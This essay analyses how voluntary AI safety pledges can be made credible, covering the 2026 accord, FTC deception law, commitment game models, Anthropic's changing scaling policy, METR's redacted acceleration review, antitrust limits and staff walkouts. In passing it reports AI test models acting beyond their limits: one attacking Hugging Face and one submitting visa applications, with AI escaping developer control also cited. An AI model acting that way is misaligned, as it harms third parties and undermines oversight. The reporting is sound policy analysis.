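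The record partly supports these critics. Biden's White House issued the executive order it had promised, but Trump rescinded it, and Congress never passed the comprehensive legislation. On the day of the 2026 accord, Trump said that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Yet it is hard to show that the pledges caused any of this, since Congress might have failed to pass a law even without them. Several states acted without waiting for Congress. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a wave of state laws on transparency, incident reports and audits, including a California law on validating AI auditors that the governor signed within weeks of the accord.

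A pledge can help bring about a law by serving as a draft. The accord's internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight have counterparts in the FRONTIER Act, and a company that has publicly called these steps "critical" will find it awkward to tell Congress they are unworkable. This benefit depends on someone introducing the bill and Congress passing it.

### How a broken pledge could become a deception case

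A pledge might acquire legal force without a new law through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), the agency considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and matters to the consumer's decision.

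Suppose a company announces that an independent auditor checks its controls, but it has hired no one. A hospital buys access to the company's model partly because of the announcement. The announcement is a false statement that a reasonable buyer would believe, and it affected the purchase. If the FTC acted, it would be punishing the company for misleading a customer about its own product, not enforcing the accord. The agency has long pursued companies that broke their published privacy policies in much the same way. The accord's wording might help the agency, because the signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

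The argument works best for precise promises. Whether a company has an auditor is a plain matter of fact, but a company accused of lacking "robust" controls can produce an expert who finds them robust. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and many people who use a chatbot to write emails have never heard of the accord. If a company meant to convene its board committee and later changed its mind, its original announcement was not a lie. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company kept advertising a review that never took place.

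Making companies liable for their public promises also creates a perverse incentive. Their lawyers will advise them to promise less or to use vaguer wording, such as "will aim to."

The FTC is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, as an agency spokesperson confirmed on 30 September, the day after the signing. The inquiry covers unfair and deceptive practices, probably including harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control, according to a person with knowledge of it cited in the Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands covering safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*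 reports that the demands also cover some marketing materials. These are the most relevant here, because investigators could compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their internal documents show.

However, the FTC took the first steps in its inquiry before July, months before anyone signed the accord, so the inquiry is not about the accord. When the inquiry became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). No one has yet tested whether a breach of the accord would count as deception.

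It is even less certain whether the FTC would want to bring a case over a broken safety pledge. In December 2025 it cancelled its own order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, partly on the grounds that the order "unduly burdens" innovation. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the resulting policy, under which the agency has pulled back from cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about them. A broken safety pledge fits better into the second category, so the FTC could still bring a case in principle.

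Much then depends on Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC. He opposed the Rytr settlement before he became chair, but by the autumn of 2026 he was arguing that companies should answer for what their AI tools do. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, remarks on how much had changed in two years. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December deadlines with the companies, so he will know better than most outsiders what they promised. But if the FTC sued, he would be suing companies over an arrangement that his administration has praised. The FTC has binding power, but its officials decide whether to use it against a signatory, and they may prefer not to.

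State officials can act separately from the federal government, so a company that has good relations with Washington still has to consider them. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in mid-October, the day before the FTC's demands became public.

### A model in which pledges work

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models whether a pledge would do better if it carried a penalty. Two teams race to develop a powerful AI system and win a large prize. At each step, a team can follow safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster by a factor of s. If a team that skips them wins, there is a probability r that a disaster wipes out everything it gained.

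This example uses s = 1.5, as the paper does in its main examples, and leaves out the small costs and earnings along the way. The prize is measured per unit of time, so a safe team that wins alone gets 1. Two safe teams split the prize, getting 0.5 each. Two unsafe teams finish faster but may lose everything, so each can expect (1 − r) × 0.75. An unsafe team that races a safe one wins outright and can expect (1 − r) × 1.5, while the safe team gets nothing.

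If r is 0.6, two safe teams get 0.5 each and two unsafe teams get only 0.3 each. But an unsafe team facing a safe rival expects 0.6, so each team is tempted to be unsafe, and both end up worse off. This conflict arises when r lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), which is 33% to 78% in the example. Below that range, both teams do better by taking the risk. Above it, disaster is so likely that safe conduct prevails without intervention.

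Han and colleagues then let the teams make a pact before the race. The pact takes effect only if both agree, and a team that joins and then cheats can face a penalty that cuts its speed from 1.5 to 0.5. In one version, the other team imposes the penalty and loses some speed itself. If it loses 0.3, it slows from 1 to 0.7 and is still faster than the cheat. If it loses 1, it stops. In another version, an outside institution imposes the penalty and the honest team loses no speed.

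The researchers simulated a population of 100 such teams that tend to copy successful strategies. Where the conflict was real, teams that joined the pact, kept it and punished cheats came to dominate at the lower risks in the range. At higher risks, teams that acted safely without any pact took over. When punishing cheats put the punisher at a large disadvantage, some teams signed and cheated. Punishment by an outside institution produced similar results, though a weaker penalty made it less effective in the range where it was needed.

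The model also supports a milder version of the case against regulation. When every team that skipped precautions faced punishment, teams became too cautious at low levels of risk, where skipping precautions would have benefited everyone. A voluntary pact avoided this because it punished only teams that promised safety and then broke the promise, so a team could openly decline to sign and skip precautions without being punished.

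The model supports some pledges, but not ones like the 2026 accord, in which the companies agreed on no penalty. It is hard to see how they could impose one on each other. Slowing down a rival is close to what antitrust law forbids, and Crowell & Moring point out that plaintiffs have already sued the companies over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Having an outside institution impose the penalty would be legally safer, but would require the FTC or Congress to act.

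Han and colleagues also assume that cheating is discovered after a single step. A real company could neglect its internal controls for months before anyone noticed. The model also includes only the racing teams' gains and losses, so the finding that taking risks is best for everyone at low values of r ignores bystanders whom a disaster might harm. Including them would make the range in which safety needs enforcing start at a lower value of r.

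### Who could leave

Companies can leave any of the three pledges without permission, and new developers do not have to join. Signatories have reasons to stay, such as good relations with the White House and customers who like to hear about audits, but those reasons may weaken if a rival that never signed begins to pull ahead.

Customers can sometimes leave too. A business that builds on one company's model can often switch to another's, and a large one can negotiate a contractual right to see audit results, which makes part of a pledge enforceable in court. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models this relationship as a repeated game in which users decide whether to keep using and monitoring an AI system based on its developer's past behaviour. The game describes how people respond to a failing product reasonably well, but it fits safety promises less well because customers see how a model performs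 at work and not what happened during its tests. Several of the 2026 incidents took place in testing, and the victims were other organisations. OpenAI's customers could have stopped paying after the attack on Hugging Face, but the model may well have been working perfectly for them. They would also have had to find a better supplier, and two of the obvious alternatives, Anthropic and Meta, had their own incidents to disclose.

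The public can hardly leave at all, because even someone who has never used a chatbot could be harmed if a model helps to make a biological weapon or breaks into a hospital's computers. People can only speak up, and they are doing so. In a poll that CBS News cites, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

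Only the government could seriously hurt the companies by leaving the accord, because it can replace a pledge with a law. A company that expects strict legislation if the accord fails has a strong reason to make it work. Trump weakened that threat on the day of the signing by promising not to restrict the technology. He hasn't abandoned it completely, since he had said the week before that the Department of Justice and other agencies would "rein things in if we have to". His task force showed a little more willingness to intervene in October, when it told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies, and traces it to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications to the State Department.

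## Anthropic's promise to stop if safeguards fall short

The pledges to governments let each company decide what is too dangerous. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had already made a stricter promise on its own in September 2023. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. No rival had made such a promise at the time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now promises to hold back only in two situations, which depend on what its rivals do.

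### How the promise changed

The first policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, which grew stricter as models became more dangerous. Anthropic originally wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens with a plainer promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with the same promise.

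| Version | What would stop training or release | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Models outgrow the company's ability to follow its safety procedures | First version |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model capable of catastrophic harm lacks adequate safeguards | Full tests every six months instead of three; an AI's ability to copy itself and survive unaided now leads to more testing, no longer automatically to stricter safeguards |
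| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | The same | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance; level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Two situations that depend on rivals | Public safety goals and regular risk reports in place of most fixed requirements |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | The same two | Two revisions of the threshold for automated AI research; more say for outside trustees over external reviews |

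Some of these changes loosened a requirement shortly before it would have applied. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. It dropped that promise in March 2025, and two months later it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests for level 4 that the first version had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4.

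Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it responded by doubling the interval between tests. It argued that rushing makes the tests worse. That is plausible, but it is hard for outsiders to rely on a promise that the company loosens whenever keeping it is inconvenient.

The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, decide whether the risks are acceptable and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that rivals' models already pose.

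The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which cannot veto them. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic can therefore withdraw its promise without breaking it or giving advance notice.

The remaining part of the promise to stop is in an appendix about competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither clause applies when rivals are close behind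 and their safeguards are poor or unknown, which is probably the most likely situation and is also the most dangerous. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this doesn't commit it to doing so.

### The company's reasons and the critics' objections

Anthropic's main reason for the decision is that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it made the decision because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

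The announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026), adds two practical reasons. First, the thresholds were much vaguer than the company had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. Second, the company doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND describes its strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

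Anthropic also argues that the old policy did some good. It says its staff built better filters against questions about biological weapons because they had to meet level 3, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. If that is right, the promise changed what several companies did, even though Anthropic later withdrew it.

The critics' best point is that Anthropic withdrew its promise before having to pause alone, a situation that by its own account "has not yet arisen". A promise to stop is only worth something when stopping would hurt the company, and competition was no surprise in 2023. If Anthropic intended to stop only if others did, it could have said so at the start. Instead it published what many readers took for an unconditional promise and gained trust from it for more than two years. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi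 objects that the company now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to itself. He still prefers an open withdrawal to a silent breach, and it is hard to disagree with him there.

Anthropic also argues as if its rivals' speed were fixed. Each new Claude model gives other developers a reason to hurry and their investors a reason to fund the faster work. A pause by one of the leading companies might therefore slow the others a little, and by continuing, Anthropic adds to the pressure it cites. The size of this effect is unclear, but if it is small, Anthropic's case is strong.

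### Pausing when the other company may not

The table shows the competitive problem for two companies, A and B, that each choose whether to pause or continue. A's payoff comes first, and the numbers are illustrative.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B both do better if both pause than if both continue. But A gains by continuing whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B pauses, 1 instead of 0 if B continues), and the same is true for B. If A promises to pause no matter what B does, B continues and gets 4.

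Suppose A promises to pause if and only if B does. If B believes this, it will pause, because it gets 3 by pausing and 1 by continuing. B can no longer gain by continuing while A pauses. But A could still get 4 by breaking its promise once B has paused, so B needs some way to check on A.

The conditional promise also works only if A can tell that B has paused. Anthropic's second clause requires "strong evidence" about rivals, and without it the company is free to continue. Suppose B pauses but A can confirm this only one time in five. B then expects 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from pausing, compared with 1 from continuing, so it continues. The chance of confirmation has to exceed one in three for pausing to be B's better choice. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its clauses apply.

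Other companies tie their safeguards to competitors differently. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind made a looser reservation in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It named no event that would release it from adopting them.

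Under OpenAI's clause, the safeguards stay in place until a rival does something that outsiders can see. Under Anthropic's, the duty to delay starts only once the company has good evidence about its rivals, so uncertainty leaves it free to go on. (Anthropic's own 2024 policy had a footnote much like OpenAI's clause, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The old promise was never quite as unconditional as both the company and its critics now suggest.)

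### When anyone can sign and leave

A conditional clause is one way for a company to exit its own promise. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, examine what happens when both sides can leave an agreement without penalty. Two players first decide whether to accept a commitment. If both accept, each gives up a small amount to maintain it. They then choose to cooperate, defect or exit. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If either player exits, both get a fixed sum between 0 and 1.

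In a simulated population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever does better, the option to exit made players slightly more willing to sign than in the ordinary game, where they have to play. But cooperation fell almost to zero as soon as signing reduced a player's payoff at all, and many players left. Suppose the payoff for leaving is 0.5. If a share c of the players who stay cooperate and the rest defect, a cooperator's expected payoff is c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1, so staying to cooperate beats leaving only if more than three in four of the others cooperate. But the payoff for defecting is always 1 higher than for cooperating, so that share tends to shrink, which makes the certain 0.5 more attractive.

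Song and Han then add an institution that rewards players under one of two rules. The strict rule rewards only players who sign and cooperate. The flexible rule rewards all who sign and don't defect, including those who sign and leave. Both can produce widespread cooperation if the reward is large enough (above about 0.75 in one of the main examples), but the flexible rule has a loophole. With a reward of 0.5 and an exit payoff of 0.9, a player who signs and leaves is certain to get 1.4 before the cost of signing. A player who signs and cooperates gets 1.5 if the partner does the same and −0.5 if the partner defects, so most people would sign and leave.

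The strict rule therefore produces more cooperation. The flexible rule can still leave the players better off overall when the payoff from exit is high and there is little money for rewards, because it lets them leave for a good alternative.

Anthropic's 2026 policy resembles the flexible rule, since the company can carry on without breaching the policy and still get whatever credit customers and governments give it for having one. But a player who exits in the model ends the game for both sides and harms nobody, whereas an AI company that leaves a safety agreement keeps competing. Its exit looks more like defection, and the flexible rule's advantage would mostly disappear if the model included the harm to everyone else.

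### What METR was allowed to see

Whether Anthropic's clauses apply depends on facts inside the company, above all on how far AI has taken over its research. The policy's threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, and the speedup is plausibly due to automated research and seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Twice the normal rate means two years of progress in one, so if models would normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in that year.

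In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, look into this for about 11 weeks. According to a list reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free access to their models.

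METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months.

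The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and list what was missing. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The risk of speeding up others is a serious reason, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material it covers, because commercial sensitivity would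 justify the same redactions.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them too. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but the policy's threshold is 2, and a reader of the public version would have thought the company was safely below it.

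METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but disagrees about the threshold, which it says Anthropic may plausibly have crossed by then. In its first criticism of the year, in May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

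This improves on a pledge that nobody outside can check. METR could observe a good deal of Anthropic's conduct, but it couldn't prove to anyone else what it had seen, because Anthropic controlled the evidence. METR was also there at Anthropic's invitation. The policy requires an outside review only when the company has heavily redacted a risk report on a highly capable model, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Even then, the reviewer can only give an opinion, and a review that the trust requests may stay private. Within the company, at least 200 employees receive the full risk reports and could notice a misleading public version. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff received them.

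### A safety threshold in a securities filing

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

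Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's thresholds for AI research came with required safeguards, and the company promised not to train or deploy dangerous models unless its safeguards were adequate. Under the 2026 policy, crossing a threshold mainly triggers the outside reviews and may allow the two clauses about competitors to take effect. Those clauses apply to "highly capable" models, and a company that has met the threshold only by expecting future progress could argue that it doesn't have such a model yet.

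The filing gives the statement more legal weight than a blog post would. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in the offering can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration document, without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. The statutory protection for honest forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. If Anthropic described a safety procedure in the document as being in use when it wasn't, investors could have a good case.

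But securities law is about whether statements are true, so it doesn't make a company keep a policy that it has described accurately. A careful filing will also warn that the policy may change. Courts tend to treat broad statements of values as aspirations. In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled that Hewlett-Packard's ethics code was too aspirational to count as a false statement to investors, even though the chief executive had publicly promoted the code and then broken it. Statements of expectation are also hard to challenge. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, although a company can still mislead investors by leaving out what it knows about the basis for the opinion.

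Another mismatch is that investors can recover only what they lost on their shares. If Anthropic understated how fast its AI was improving, the correction might well raise the share price, so shareholders would have nothing to claim, even if the public would have wanted to know. They would have a claim after a disaster that made the share price fall, but by then the promise would have failed.

### Why the companies can't simply sign a contract

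In principle, a joint contract would solve the problem in the payoff table. The leading companies could agree to slow down together, let auditors in and pay a heavy, court-enforceable penalty for cheating. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.

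Antitrust law is the obstacle to an agreement among AI companies to slow down. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release better products more slowly looks a lot like one. Good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 engineers defended a professional rule against competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies could argue that their case is different because they would be limiting a hazard to third parties, not protecting their fees, but relying on that argument would be a large risk.

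On 18 September, six days after Amodei's call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown, which is much less than a contract, amounted to an illegal agreement. This is a particular problem for conditional pledges. A company that says it will slow down if its rivals do is trying to influence their decisions. That is the purpose of the pledge, but it also makes the pledge look like collusion.

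Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Opponents of exemptions generally argue that companies can use them to disguise limits on price or quality competition, and that the law already allows much useful cooperation. Competitors can usually share safety research or develop common tests, as the signatories of the September accord plan to do, without agreeing on how fast anyone may develop AI.

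Guidance would help with that kind of cooperation, but less with a joint slowdown. The Department of Justice can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue, and ordinary subscribers filed the September suit. Only Congress could reliably protect the companies from such suits, by passing an exemption or ordering the slowdown itself.

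## Staff who can leave

The employees of an AI company see test results that outsiders never see, and the company still needs them to build its next model. If it breaks a safety promise, it might lose people it can't easily replace. That risk could make the promise credible even where customers are indifferent and regulators have no power, but only if enough employees would leave. Similarly, medieval merchants had no army or court to protect them abroad, so they could punish a ruler who cheated them only by staying away.

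### Why one merchant's departure doesn't matter

A ruler who wanted foreign trade promised to keep merchants and their goods safe. Once the merchants had arrived, he could rob them, or save the cost of guarding them and let others rob them. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) examines what made such a promise credible, and Greif later expanded the argument in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

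A ruler who cheats a merchant loses that merchant's taxes, because the merchant doesn't come back. This loss deters cheating while merchants are few, but not once trade has grown to its most valuable level, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that when x merchants visit a city in a season, their trade is worth x × (2,000 − x) in total. It peaks at 1,000 merchants, who trade goods worth 1,000,000. The city takes 10% in tax and spends 5% on protection, so at the peak each merchant brings in 100 and costs 50. The city cares about the future enough that losing 1 in every later season is as bad as losing 2 today. (In the earlier notation, d is two thirds.)

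If the city leaves one merchant unprotected, it saves 50. When he stays away the next season, the other 999 take over nearly all his business, and total trade falls by 1. The city loses 0.05 a season, a total loss of 0.1 in present value.

| Who stays away afterwards | Trade per season | City's total loss | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheated merchant | 999,999 | 0.1 | yes, it saves 50 |
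| The cheated merchant and 19 friends | 999,600 | 40 | yes, it saves 50 |
| Everyone except 666 boycott-breakers | 888,444 | about 11,156 | yes, if the city cheats at least 224 merchants at once |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 100,000 | no, even cheating everyone saves only 50,000 |

Greif and his co-authors prove the general version. At the most valuable level of trade, an additional merchant adds nothing to the total, so the total barely falls when a small group leaves. A total boycott works because the city then has to compare what it saves on each merchant with what the average merchant brings in, which is still high. The promise holds if the cost of protection is no more than d/(1−d) times the city's profit after that cost. Here the cost is 5% and the limit is 2 × 5%, or 10%, so the promise holds.

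The third row is awkward because a merchant whom nobody has harmed has little reason to give up a profitable journey. During a boycott, the few merchants who still come are worth a lot to the city, so it has good reason to treat them well, and they know it. With these numbers, up to 666 merchants could keep coming, each relying only on their own threat to stay away. With those merchants still trading, the boycott deters the city from cheating a handful of merchants, but not from cheating a quarter of all merchants.

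According to this account, the merchants also had to punish anyone who defied the group. Their guilds could do so because a guild usually held exclusive trading rights in its home town, and a disloyal member risked losing them.

In 1280 the German merchants in Bruges and most other foreign traders moved their business to Aardenburg to protest their treatment, and two years later Bruges gave in. It then kept its word to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans, whose local association could not control traders back home. In 1284 the German towns boycotted Norway, and when Bremen refused to join, they shut its merchants out of all their trading posts abroad. After that, the Germans could boycott a city without the other foreign traders. Their boycott of 1307 to 1309 forced Bruges to come to terms, and trade there flourished for the next fifty years.

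Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that controlling membership was enough, so guilds did not need to punish their own members. This disagreement matters less for AI companies, because the company decides whom to hire and staff cannot punish a colleague who ignores a walkout, except perhaps by ending a friendship.

Rulers often encouraged foreign merchants to form guilds, even though a guild could drive a harder bargain. A ruler whose promises nobody believed lost trade, so he gained from dealing with a guild strong enough to punish him if he broke them. An AI company that wants people to believe its safety pledges has a similar reason to let its staff organise around those pledges.

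### Journal editors who resigned together

Disputes between owners and staff are mostly private, which makes it hard to measure how often leaving works. Academic journals are an exception. A commercial publisher usually owns the title, the journal's reputation depends on editors who can quit, and when they do, they tend to announce it. Cumming (2026), in *Owning What Can Quit*, coded all 57 mass resignations that the website Retraction Watch recorded between 2015 and 2026. (Cumming is a finance professor and took part in one of the other disputes he describes, as an incoming editor.)

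Owners rarely reversed course after a resignation. They did so in 3 of the 57 cases, all in disputes over individual papers. None did so in the 19 cases where the owner had replaced an editor or pushed one out, but the difference between 0 of 19 and 3 of 38 is small enough to be chance.

Threats to resign can still work. An owner who expects to lose more from a walkout than it gains from its policy will give way before anyone leaves, so the dispute never appears on a list of resignations. The list mostly contains disputes in which the owner was prepared to lose its editors or thought they were bluffing. Cumming found one documented success, at the *European Law Journal* in 2018, where the publisher Wiley tried to appoint chief editors without consulting the board. The board protested publicly, and Wiley agreed to an open competition. Two years later the board did resign, over a new contract,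 and Wiley didn't give way.

Resigning editors can still hurt an owner by founding a rival journal, but whether they do depends partly on who is ready to host it. Where a publisher owned the journal but a scholarly society had adopted it, the editors or the society launched or announced a successor in six of seven cases, compared with 17 of 38 where no society was involved. After adjusting for field, period and type of dispute, Cumming puts the gap at 43 percentage points. But two of those six successors were only announced, and without them the gap shrinks to 18 points, which could be chance. The result is more robust for medicine, where non-profit hosts are scarce. Only 3 of 19 walkouts there led to a new journal, compared with 22 of 38 in other fields.

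Cumming also models the walkout. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner's new policy harms each board member who stays by 2 units, and a place on a successful new journal benefits her by 6. The new journal needs half the board to succeed, and the burden of moving varies from person to person. For 20% of the board, that burden is below 2, so they leave whatever the others do. For 80%, including the first 20%, it is below 8, so they leave if they are sure the new journal will succeed.

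If everyone expects the new journal to fail, 20% leave, it fails, and the rest are glad they stayed. If everyone expects it to succeed, 80% leave, it succeeds, and they are glad they went. Both outcomes are stable, even though the members and their opinions of the owner are the same in each. For a member whose cost of moving is 5, staying is worth −2, and leaving is worth 1 if the journal succeeds and −5 if it fails, so she leaves only if she thinks it is more likely to succeed than fail.

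If a host promises to support the new journal however few people come, 80% leave without having to guess what their colleagues will do. A public letter signed by most of the board helps less, but it lets each member see how many others are ready to leave.

### OpenAI in November 2023

AI staff have once threatened to leave together, and the threat worked within days. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. About 600 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft, which had said it had jobs for all of them. As Cumming points out, the board gave in before anyone had left. Altman returned, and people acceptable to him replaced most of the board.

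Conditions were close to ideal for the staff. Some 78% had signed, and everyone could see it. Microsoft had made an offer that removed the risk of leaving alone. The board's decision was a single public act, so nobody needed to investigate whether it had happened.

But the staff were defending a chief executive, not a safety promise. By threatening to leave, they defeated the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI's commercial arm. This weakened a binding institution, because the board was the only body that could overrule the company's management.

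A walkout over safety would lack most of these advantages. Employees own shares in the company, and Altman's return protected the value of those shares, whereas a walkout to delay a profitable model would reduce it. A broken safety promise is also much easier to dispute than a dismissal. Medieval merchants had the same problem. News travelled slowly, traders often disagreed about whether a ruler had broken an agreement, and part of a guild's job was to find out.

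### The computing pledge and the price of speaking

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI made a disputable safety promise. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The promise left OpenAI a lot of room, even though it sounds precise. The words "to date" fixed the amount in 2023, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2% of the new total. OpenAI published no schedule, so it could deliver nothing for a year and still say that it would deliver later. The team could see the allocation, but outsiders couldn't, and the team had no way to enforce the promise in court.

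In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month, and two other senior figures, John Schulman and Lilian Weng, left later in the year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

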